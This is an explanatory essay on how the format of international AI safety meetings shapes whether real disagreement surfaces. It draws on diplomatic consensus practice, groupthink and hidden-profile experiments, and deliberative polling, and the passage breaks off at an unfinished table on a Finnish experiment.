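# Designing international AI safety meetings so that real disagreement is heard

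## AI summits, the institute network and what consensus means in them

International meetings on AI safety bring governments, AI companies and scientists together to discuss the risks of advanced AI systems. Three sets of these meetings have started since 2023: a series of summits that moves between host countries, a network of government institutes that test AI models, and a yearly dialogue at the United Nations. Many of the meetings end in an agreed text, and readers of that text often cannot tell how far apart the participants were. This is partly because of politics, which no organiser controls, and partly because of format, meaning who attends, who speaks first, what is public, how decisions are made and what document comes out of the meeting.

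### The meetings

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and Britain hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to help shape the summit.

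Heads of government, ministers, company executives, researchers and civil society groups attend the summits. Participation has widened since Seoul, where the leaders who took part came from the G7 and a few other countries. In New Delhi, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted the closing declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* puts the number above 90. All four summits produced a declaration or statement. Participants negotiate these texts and must accept the wording, but the texts are not binding.

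*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) also credits the series with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises companies made in Seoul, and with an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Unlike the declarations, the 2026 edition of that report did not need governments' agreement. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated an adviser, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content.

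The institute network is smaller and more technical. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their officials compare methods for measuring what advanced AI systems can do. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government announced the change in a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

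The UN's forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings together governments and other interested groups once a year for up to two days. It does not cover military AI, under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The next session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

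The forum's two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and draft a summary of each session. They issue this chair's summary on their own authority, and participants need not accept it. In 2027 the new co-chairs must also hold talks among governments to negotiate a text of "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. Delegates who could let a summary pass in 2026 will then have to decide what wording they can accept.

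The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in their personal capacity, with no more than two from any one nationality or affiliation, and each year they present a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the two declined to make policy recommendations, saying this would politicise the panel's work on evidence.

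### Consensus as a procedure and as a state of opinion

Diplomats use "consensus" for a procedure in which a meeting adopts a text without a vote because nobody formally objects. The classic wording, "the absence of any formal objection", is in the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. In ordinary speech, the word means that the participants hold the same view, which the procedure does not require. Ebo and Prizeman, both officials of the UN's disarmament office, note in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026) that states can, and often do, "join consensus" while keeping specific reservations or substantive concerns.

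Someone must also decide whether consensus exists. According to the glossary of InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental treaties, the presiding officer does this by subjectively judging the sense of the meeting. This usually goes unnoticed because nobody objects, but someone did object at the 2010 UN climate conference in Cancún, Mexico.

The parties to the climate convention had never agreed on their rules of procedure. At each session they applied draft rules, leaving out rule 42 on voting, and so decided by consensus. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* records that on the opening day Papua New Guinea complained that this practice led to "the lowest common denominator" and asked for a vote "when all else fails". Bolivia, India and Saudi Arabia defended the practice.

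In the closing plenary on the night of 10 December, the conference president, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, invited the parties to adopt the main decision, the outcome of three years of negotiation. Bolivia opposed it. According to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its sixteenth session* (2011), Espinosa ruled that the record would fully reflect Bolivia's position, heard two more statements, including another from Bolivia, and declared the decision adopted.

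The quarrel was over the meaning of "consensus". According to Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the talks, Bolivia's ambassador, Pablo Solón, held that consensus required that no one explicitly object. Climate Action's *Cancun agreement is ecocide says UN ambassador* quotes Espinosa's reply that "the rule of consensus does not mean unanimity" and gave no delegation a veto. The American envoy, Todd Stern, said that since the parties had never adopted their rules, their practice had been closer to "general agreement".

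Solón had the stronger case on what consensus means, but no adopted rule held Espinosa to that definition. Vihma (2011), in *A climate of consensus*, judged that Cancún had stretched the concept further than ever in the climate talks, but thought that the UN process most needed decisions with some substance to keep its legitimacy. The rules did require consensus at the March 2013 conference called to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty, and objections from Syria, Iran and North Korea blocked its adoption there. DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* recounts that some states argued that the support of the overwhelming majority was consensus enough. After the conference failed to adopt the treaty, its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which passed it by 154 votes to 3 with 23 abstentions.

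After the gavel fell at Cancún, Norway said that many in the audience shared Bolivia's concerns, according to Third World Resurgence. The official record of the decision contains one objection, so readers cannot tell from it how many other delegations had doubts or how serious those doubts were.

AI summits work by a looser rule than either conference. Countries endorse a declaration individually, so a government that dislikes the text can decline to sign, and the host still publishes it. Readers can see which governments refused, but not why they refused or what reservations the signatories had.

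### Performed consensus and a test for it

Performed consensus is agreement shown on stage or in an outcome text that the participants' private or separately stated positions do not support. One can test for it by comparing each sentence of the outcome document that attributes a shared view to the participants with what they said on the same point in submissions before the meeting, statements after the adoption, anonymous surveys, or minutes released years later. If a participant who allowed the sentence holds a position that conflicts with it, the agreement on that point was performed.

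A UN working group on the security of information technology, which ran from 2021 to 2025, fails the test on several points. It adopted all four of its reports by consensus. Yet Ebo and Prizeman reproduce a joint statement of July 2023 in which eleven states, among them China, Russia and Iran, objected to the language on human rights, humanitarian law and gender and reserved the right to reject provisions that contradicted their national laws and values. In July 2025 the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs of the final report over gender and the UN's development goals. The working group published written explanations of position in a separate compendium, so readers can find the dissent there but not in the reports.

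The test doesn't work where participants made no separate statements, or where the text is so vague that no position conflicts with it. A defiant statement made after the adoption may also be a performance for an audience at home.

The first UN Dialogue shows a further difficulty. Six months of consultations brought in over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills and computing power to use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' summary has four "areas of emerging convergence": the promise of AI weighed against its risks, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. These points don't contradict the submissions,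 since a charity that ranked safety first could accept all four, but they leave out the split over priorities. So the test should also cover differences that participants stated beforehand and the outcome document omits.

The scientific panel has met the same complaint. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, a critique in Tech Policy Press, objects that the panel presented a "smoothed broad consensus" and noted only that "no member endorses every point". That caveat honestly acknowledges disagreement, but readers can't learn from it which points are disputed.

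### Disagreements of fact, of value and of interest

Some objections are worth more effort to bring out than others. Substantive dissent is a stated disagreement about facts, values or interests that bears on what should be done, with reasons given. Solón's objection at Cancún qualifies because he argued that the text would let temperatures rise by four degrees. A delegation that only "reserves its position" gives the others nothing to answer.

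A disagreement of fact is about how the world is or will be, for example whether current tests would reveal that a model can help someone build a weapon. Evidence could in principle settle it. A disagreement of value is about what matters and how much. Two people with the same forecast may still differ on how much risk the benefits of AI justify. A disagreement of interest is about who gains and who loses. A country that is home to leading AI companies and a country that buys their products may agree on every fact and principle and still want different rules.

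Disputes over facts, values and interests need different kinds of meetings. Disputes of fact need specialists who have time, data and no duty to defend an official position. The most useful thing they can produce is a crux, a question whose answer would change the position of at least one side. More data does little to resolve a dispute of value, which needs a wide range of people and a chance for them to give their reasons. Only someone with authority to speak for a government or a company can state its interests, and such people seldom do so candidly in public.

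A format that suits one kind of disagreement can therefore exclude another. Because the UN panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, they can argue about evidence but cannot commit a government or disclose the terms it would accept. The ranking of capacity-building against safety has the opposite weakness, because it shows governments' priorities but not their reasons. A government may put capacity-building first because it thinks the risks are remote, believes poorer people's access matters more, or hopes for investment, and each reason calls for a different reply.

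### Four reasons for silence

Participants who disagree may still say nothing, and the remedy depends on why.

Some participants keep quiet about their doubts because they mistake others' silence for agreement. Others know their doubts are shared but fear for their reputation. A scientist may not want to look alarmist, and a junior official may not want to contradict a minister. Delegates may also be under instructions from their capital, whatever they privately think. And some negotiators keep quiet because revealing which clause their delegation could give up would weaken its bargaining position.

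An anonymous poll during the meeting, with results shown to everyone, should help people who think they are alone in their view and people who fear for their reputations. It would do much less for delegates under instructions, who may report a personal view but cannot act on it until someone at home changes those instructions. Negotiators with a position to protect have a reason to answer falsely even when nobody can identify them, because the result affects the talks. They need a private channel or a trade that rewards candour. Norway's remark at Cancún fits all four explanations, so an organiser cannot tell from it which remedy would have worked there.

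### The choices organisers make

Velasco and colleagues examine five design elements of the summits to assess whether the series will last and produce results: the hosting arrangement, secretariat, choice of participants, agenda-setting and frequency of meetings. Whether participants speak their minds depends on a somewhat different set of eight format choices, the features of a meeting that its organisers set.

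- Composition is the choice of who is in the room. The institute network has ten members; the UN Dialogue is open to every state, and to companies, researchers and civil society.
- Speaking order covers who talks first, and for how long. In the thematic sessions of the 2026 Dialogue, according to a transcript from the United Nations, states and other groups spoke after the opening discussions, from a list on which they had put their names in advance. Ministers at Cancún had three minutes each.
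- Anonymity separates a remark from its author. The talks that Tanner and colleagues summarise ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The published summary records a split over what would make Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk seriously, with no names on either side.
- Publicity determines what outsiders can watch or read, and when.
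- The decision rule may be consensus, a vote or endorsement one by one. Votes leave a finer record. Of the 63 proposals that the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted at its latest session, Ebo and Prizeman count 49 that went to a vote, with 160 further votes on single paragraphs.
- Control of the draft belongs to whoever writes the first version and decides on changes. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft of the New Delhi text, sent to EU governments with a blank where the number of endorsing countries would go.
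- The outcome document can take the form of a negotiated text, a chair's summary or a report by independent experts. A meeting can also decline to adopt a contested text and merely "take note" of it, as the climate conference in Copenhagen did in 2009; more than 140 countries then declared their support separately.
- Work between meetings includes consultations, joint studies and pre-meetings, the informal and unrecorded discussions in which participants settle positions before the official session opens. For Geneva in 2027 the Swiss government plans a series of preparatory events, the "Road to Geneva", open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society.

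## Laboratory experiments on groupthink, unshared information and dissent

Psychologists have tested several of these format choices in the laboratory, mainly who is in the group, who speaks first and whether somebody has the job of objecting. Much of this work goes back to the theory of groupthink, which Irving Janis published in 1972 and revised in 1982. The theory is far better known than the evidence for it justifies. Later experiments on how groups pool what their members know are more useful for planning meetings.

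### A theory built on fiascoes

Janis used "groupthink" for what happens when the members of a close-knit group want unanimity so badly that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. He studied historical cases, comparing four American decisions that ended badly with two he thought good, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) recounts the four bad decisions: Admiral Kimmel's focus on training despite warnings of a possible attack on Pearl Harbor, Truman's order to cross into North Korea in 1950, Kennedy's approval of the Bay of Pigs invasion, and Johnson's escalation of the Vietnam War. Janis added Nixon's Watergate cover-up in 1982.

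Janis concluded that groupthink becomes likely when a group is cohesive, has little contact with outsiders, follows a leader who promotes a preferred answer, and lacks a methodical procedure for examining its options. The later version of the theory added a shared ideology, stress from an outside threat and low self-esteem. Janis expected groups in these conditions to show eight symptoms. Members think the group cannot fail, believe in its moral rightness, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They put pressure on dissenters, keep their own doubts to themselves and believe that everyone agrees, while some act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the rest. The group then considers too few options, neglects the risks of the one it prefers and makes little use of experts.

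If Janis was right about the causes of groupthink, an organiser can counter it by bringing in outsiders, keeping the leader from announcing a preference at the start, and setting a procedure that takes the group through every option and its risks.

Janis chose cases whose outcomes he already knew, which is reasonable for developing a theory but makes them a poor test of it. In an exchange with Janis over Watergate, Bertram Raven analysed the relationships among twelve men in Nixon's circle and found no mutual attraction, only loyalty to Nixon and a wish to belong. Janis replied that the group that mattered had five members, and that those five were cohesive. He may have been right, but if he can redefine the group after seeing the evidence, the theory cannot be disproved.

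Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) scored 19 international crises that American presidents handled between 1947 and 1973. Crises with more faults in the decision process tended to have worse outcomes for US interests and more conflict afterward. This supports the last step of Janis's theory, that a bad process leads to a bad result, but not his account of what makes the process bad. Tetlock and colleagues (1992) rated ten cases from historians' descriptions, and their ratings agreed with Janis's classification of the seven he had studied. Faulty group structure and procedure strongly predicted the push for agreement, while cohesion predicted it only weakly.

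McCauley (1989) found two kinds of agreement in the groupthink cases, and the difference matters for AI meetings. In the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, advisers publicly supported a view they privately rejected, which is performed consensus. In four other cases, including Pearl Harbor, the members had come to believe what they agreed on. An anonymous poll might have revealed the doubts of Kennedy's advisers about Cuba, but it would probably have revealed none among Admiral Kimmel's staff at Pearl Harbor. Only new information from outside could have helped them.

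### What survived the experiments

Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink since 1972. Esser's review covers the eleven laboratory studies among them.

Janis considered cohesion the most important cause of groupthink, but it had the least support in the experiments. Experimenters created cohesion by telling members, falsely, that their attitudes or personalities were compatible, by putting friends together, or by offering a reward to the best group. Two of the studies found no effect, and Leana (1985) found that members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more. When Mullen and colleagues (1994) combined nine experiments, they found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, although their data suggest that cohesion may do harm in large groups held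 together by mutual liking. Esser acknowledges that the experimenters may have created the wrong kind of cohesion, since few of them made members see themselves as a group. Still, an organiser has little reason to worry that officials in the institute network know each other too well, and trusting each other may make it easier for them to disagree.

The experiments closest to Janis's account of groupthink combined cohesion with a threat. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues gave groups labels to make them cohesive and threatened their self-esteem. According to Esser, the threat was that a video of a poor performance would be shown in training classes. Cohesive groups under threat made poor decisions, as Janis would have predicted, but so did groups with neither cohesion nor threat. In a further experiment, threatened groups made better decisions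 when they had an excuse ready in case they did poorly. If that result holds up, people think better in meetings where being wrong won't humiliate them.

The evidence on leaders is more consistent. In Flowers's experiment (1977), groups with directive leaders used fewer of the available facts and suggested fewer solutions. Richardson (1994) found that such groups censored themselves more and mentioned fewer facts. Leana's directive leaders stated their preferred solution early, and their groups tended to adopt it, but members expressed less private agreement with it, so some of the consensus was only public. One study found mixed effects: groups whose leader promoted a favourite option discouraged dissent more but also considered more alternatives.

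There is also some evidence that a group's procedures affect how much its members disagree and how well they decide. Very cohesive groups voiced the least disagreement when experimenters told them to limit their discussion, a result Turner and Pratkanis call unsurprising. Kameda and Sugimori (1993) found that groups made worse decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority could decide.

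Turner and Pratkanis conclude that few experiments have produced the bad decisions that groupthink is supposed to cause, and that no research has supported the theory's whole sequence from conditions through symptoms to results. They add that the theory seems to owe some of its acceptance to conformity. Esser thought it was too early to judge the theory. Thirteen years later, Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, still found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of its 24 variables. The findings on leaders are worth keeping, but it would be a mistake to design a meeting around the rest of the theory.

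Part of the trouble is that nobody can see self-censorship, so researchers had to ask members about it. The scales in one commercial questionnaire were so unreliable that answers to items about the same symptom barely correlated. Esser preferred a method used in three of the studies, in which the experimenter gives each member some facts that nobody else has and counts how many come up in the discussion.

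### The hidden profile

A hidden profile is a task in which group members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Suppose three testers must recommend either releasing an AI model or delaying it. There are eleven equally important facts, four for release and seven for delay. All three testers know the four facts for release and one for delay. Each also knows two facts for delay that the others don't.

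| Tester | Facts for release | Facts for delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4, all shared | 1 shared, 2 known only to X | Release, 4 to 3 |
| Y | 4, all shared | 1 shared, 2 known only to Y | Release, 4 to 3 |
| Z | 4, all shared | 1 shared, 2 known only to Z | Release, 4 to 3 |
| All three, after telling everything | 4 | 7 | Delay, 7 to 4 |

If the testers voted before the discussion, their vote would be unanimous and wrong. They would agree because each lacks some of the relevant information, not because they are afraid, following instructions or bargaining. Encouraging them to voice doubts would therefore achieve nothing.

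The numbers in the example come from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which introduced the task. Students in groups of four chose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member saw only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones, although the four members together had all the information. Stasser and Titus warned everyone that other members might have different information.

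Of the 18 groups in which everyone had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with scattered information. Discussion did not correct the mistake. In one version of the experiment, support for B, the candidate favoured by the partial information, rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it. Members also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before it, though most had already read those points.

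Stasser and Titus explain this partly by probability. If each member has a chance *p* of mentioning any fact they know, and members act independently, the chance that a fact known to *n* members comes up is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 30%, a fact known to only one person has a 30% chance of coming up, compared with 66% for a fact known to all three members of a group and 97% for a fact known to all ten members of a larger group. A larger meeting therefore makes it more likely that common knowledge will come up, but not that a fact known to only one participant will. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, because others expect them to argue for it.

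Several teams have replicated the result. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) paid subjects for picking the best option, but the groups still found it less often than they would have by guessing. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden profile studies from 25 years of research. Groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all of it, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later experiment with the same kind of task.

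Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!*, also report from the meta-analysis that the proportion of unshared facts a group brought out correlated at 0.56 with the quality of its decision, which is strong for this kind of research. The proportion of the discussion spent on unshared facts correlated at only 0.25. Bringing up a fact at all seems to matter more than discussing it at length.

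### Groups whose members disagree at the start

Stasser and Titus also expected disagreement to bring out more information and lead groups to A. To test this, they arranged the facts in some groups so that two members would lean towards B and two towards C. These groups chose A 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups in which every member's facts favoured B, and the difference was not statistically significant.

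Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, ran a better-controlled version of earlier experiments. They asked students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, one of whom was clearly the best on the full information. Each student first read a partial file and privately named a favourite. The experimenters used these answers to form groups of three, so they knew who disagreed with whom before the discussion began.

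| Group at the start | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |
| Partial information, all preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Partial information, members disagreed, nobody right | 46 | 26% |
| Partial information, members disagreed, one right | 42 | 62% |

The 26% is the most interesting figure because none of the members in those groups preferred the right candidate, yet the groups chose that candidate more often than groups whose members agreed. Twelve of the 46 groups with disagreement chose correctly, compared with 2 of the 28 that agreed, and the difference is only just statistically significant by the usual test.

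The recordings suggest that disagreement helped because groups talked longer and shared more information. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the information, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and brought up 54%. One group that agreed didn't mention any facts. Its members compared their preferences, found that they matched and chose. It made little difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three wanted different candidates.

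The 62% for groups with one correct member is harder to interpret, because the experimenters could not choose who would see the merits of the best candidate from a partial file, and the roughly one student in ten who did may also have been better at arguing. Lone supporters did worse in Stasser and Titus's experiment, where 25 groups split three to one and the lone member's candidate never won. All seven of their groups that chose A despite scattered information had at least two members who favoured A from the start.

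The difference may come from what the students believed about the task. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their students that one candidate was clearly the best and that the group had to find out which, while Stasser and Titus asked theirs who was best suited. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, an experiment in which students discussed a murder mystery, starts from the idea that groups may overlook fewer unshared facts if they believe the task has a demonstrably correct answer.

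Disagreement can also come out too early. Nicholson and colleagues describe two experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010). In the first, people who had seen the preferences of fictitious colleagues solved the task 28% of the time, compared with 61% for people who had not. Seeing preferences lowered performance even when one of them was for the right option. In the second, real groups that exchanged facts before preferences succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that exchanged preferences first.

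Together with the pilot experiment, these results suggest inviting people who disagree and asking them what they know before asking where they stand. Opening a session with prepared statements puts positions first. Changing the order won't always be enough, though. Faulmüller and colleagues (2010) calculated that almost half of all groups would fail even if members shared every fact, because people judge new facts by whether they fit what they already prefer.

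### Sincere dissenters and appointed ones

An organiser who can't find a sincere dissenter may appoint someone to play the part. A devil's advocate attacks the favoured option regardless of their own opinion of it. In dialectical inquiry, two subgroups argue for rival plans that start from opposite assumptions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews, including Schwenk (1990), to support the claim that such techniques improve group decisions. They caution that the improvement may come from the structure the techniques impose on the discussion rather than from the disagreement itself.

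The results with hidden profiles are mixed. In an experiment summarised by Nicholson and colleagues, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006) told each member of a three-person group to argue for one candidate and against the other two. These groups brought up more unshared facts than groups in free discussion, but their decisions were no better. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found better decisions in groups that used devil's advocacy. Those groups also had more personal friction, which could make the decision harder to carry out, and the benefit may shrink when the facts are more thoroughly scattered. The paper recommends the technique only for teams already used to criticising each other constructively.

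Sincere dissent has a better record than assigned dissent in these studies. Groups with one member who genuinely preferred the right candidate chose correctly 62% of the time, while members told to argue did no better than members who simply talked. These results come from different experiments, so the comparison is loose. Still, it is plausible that listeners discount an argument when they know the speaker was told to make it, and that people who believe a view keep defending it after the exercise ends. An organiser with one free seat should probably give it to someone who disagrees with the others.

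Other measures require no dissenter at all. Nicholson and colleagues' review divides them by what they achieved:

- Making the group accountable to an outside audience improved neither the exchange of information nor the decision. An earlier groupthink experiment had found that accountable groups shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks, so accountability may do more for caution than for the pooling of facts.
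- Training members to be vigilant about information got more of it into the discussion, without a matching improvement in decisions.
- Making the group rank all the options, or telling members who knows about what, improved both.

Nicholson and colleagues also tested their own method, which asked groups to imagine that the decision they had just made had failed badly, give reasons for the failure and think about how to fix the problems. In a hiring task, this improved both the exchange of information and the decisions. The exercise lets everyone criticise a choice without having to oppose the people who made it.

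Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001) gave some groups a norm of independent, critical thinking and others a norm of consensus. The groups with the critical norm did better on a hidden-profile task. A diplomatic meeting called to adopt a text by consensus starts with a consensus norm.

### From students to officials and ministers

Nearly all of these subjects were students. Those in the pilot experiment received 9 euros and a chance to win a CD voucher for a session of about 100 minutes. In both that experiment and the one by Stasser and Titus, the experimenters collected the files before the discussion, so members had to argue from memory. Officials bring their papers to meetings, which should make some of the failures less common. But unlike the students, officials may have reasons to withhold facts, and they have to defend their decisions to their governments. The experimenters also wrote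 a best answer into each task so that they could score the groups.

A technical working group in the institute network is still fairly similar to the groups in the experiments. Suppose officials from ten institutes have to decide whether a test would reveal that a model can help someone build a weapon. Each institute may have run tests that the others have not seen, so the group may well face a hidden profile. The participants also share an interest in getting the answer right.

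In these experiments, groups that had all the information from the start did better than groups with any kind of dissent, so the most effective step is to circulate every institute's results before the meeting. Where companies' confidentiality rules prevent that, a list of who has tested what would at least show participants whom to ask. The chair should collect findings before conclusions and withhold his or her own view until late, or collect first judgments anonymously in writing, as some expert surveys do. If one institute has serious doubts about the test, its staff should be in the room and have enough time to explain them. In the pilot experiment, disagreement added more than ten minutes to discussions among three people with a simple problem.

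Ministers are in a different position from the participants in these experiments. A delegation under instructions is there to bargain, and it must follow those instructions even when it learns new facts, whereas Schulz-Hardt and colleagues treat it as a fault when a group bargains over its members' starting preferences instead of discussing the information. In the experiments, a lone dissenter could win because the other members were free to change their minds, but few of the people who heard Bolivia's ambassador give his reasons at Cancún had that freedom. Disputes over values or interests also have no hidden profile to solve.

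A host government that circulates its own draft declaration before anyone has spoken resembles the directive leaders in Leana's experiment, and other governments may likewise accept the draft without agreeing with it. The effect could be weaker among governments, because they have more means of resisting than the students in the experiment did.

Much of what the experiments describe probably happens before a summit, in the capitals, when officials from the ministries of foreign affairs, industry and defence meet to write the minister's brief. They know different things and have to produce a single position, which they can still change at that stage. Technical evidence that reaches them months before the summit could affect what the minister is allowed to say there.

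## Deliberation experiments with citizens

Unlike the tasks in the hidden-profile experiments, many disputes at AI meetings have no right answer, because they are about what matters most or who should pay. Political scientists have studied such disputes by inviting citizens to discuss contested policies and measuring their opinions before and after. This evidence applies only partly to a summit, because delegates, unlike these citizens, are often not free to change their minds.

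### How a Deliberative Poll works

A Deliberative Poll tries to establish what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the steps:

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the population, stratified so that different kinds of people appear in the right proportions.
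2. Everyone in the sample answers a questionnaire before seeing any material. Where possible, a control group answers it too.
3. Participants receive a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks it for balance and accuracy. The organisers also publish the briefing, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling?*
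4. The participants meet, usually for a long weekend, in small groups to which the organisers assign them at random. A moderator tries to get the arguments on both sides discussed and gives no hint of his or her own view.
5. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts or decision makers who disagree with one another, and the panel answers them in a plenary session.
6. Participants answer the first questionnaire again, confidentially.

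The groups in a Deliberative Poll have to agree on their questions, but not on an answer. In citizens' juries, by contrast, up to two dozen people try to reach a consensus on recommendations, and citizens' assemblies also end in a recommendation. A Deliberative Poll has no show of hands, and participants can try out an argument without declaring which side they are on. Fishkin and colleagues want to study opinions free of the pressure to conform. If the participants do come to agree, the questionnaires will show it.

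### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They met in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions without being briefed or joining the discussions.

Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other, and most others in each party who took a position leaned towards their party's end. The table shows average ratings for five of the 26.

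| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16, 8.56 | 4.24, 6.15 | 2.92, 2.41 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31, 6.34 | 3.26, 2.57 | 5.05, 3.77 |
| Give every newborn child a government bond | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |
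| Commit to a Green New Deal | 8.10, 7.94 | 3.50, 2.96 | 4.59, 4.98 |

The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. Republicans shifted most on immigration, while many Democrats abandoned expensive economic proposals. Democrats' support for the newborn's bond, for example, fell from 62% to 21%. The two parties also came to like each other more. On a warmth scale that runs to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings barely changed.

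People who started at 0 or 10 moderated on all 26 proposals and moved significantly more than the control group did. The comparison with the control group matters because people at either end of the scale can only move inward. The experiment compared the whole weekend with no weekend at all, so it cannot show which part of the weekend caused the change. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls that tested the parts separately and found little or no change among people who received only the information. Some of the effects had faded by later surveys, but *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) found that participants' voting intentions still differed from the control group's about a year later.

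A format that only brought people closer would be of limited use for hearing dissent. The individual questionnaires record both convergence and remaining disagreement. They let the organisers truthfully report that the parties had moved closer on most subjects, and they let anyone see that a five-point gap remained over the Green New Deal.

### Like-minded groups in Colorado and Finland

The voters in Dallas talked with people from the other party. When the members of a group instead lean the same way, discussion often makes their views more extreme, an effect known as group polarization. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, this happens because members hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and because they compare themselves with the others and adjust their views to fit in.

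*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 citizens in Colorado. Residents of mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups tried to reach a joint position, and members gave their own opinions anonymously before and after the discussion. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and conservatives became more conservative.

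*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that the anonymous opinions also became more alike within each camp. If members had only been going along with the group in public, their anonymous answers should have stayed roughly the same. An anonymous poll at the end of such a meeting would therefore find genuine agreement, but not the variety of opinion that existed at the start. An organiser who wants a record of that variety has to collect opinions before the discussion, as Deliberative Polls do with their first questionnaire.

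A moderator and a balanced briefing, which the Colorado groups lacked, might remove the effect. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, report an experiment on immigration policy held in Finland in 2012. They surveyed people in the Turku region, scored their attitudes from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favour), and left out those in the middle. Of the 207 people who came, some joined groups of supporters or groups of opponents, and others joined mixed groups with four members from each side. Every group received the same factual briefing and discussed for about four hours with a trained moderator, under rules that members should justify their opinions and respect those of others. Another 369 people only filled in the questionnaires.

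| Participants | Average before | Average after | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
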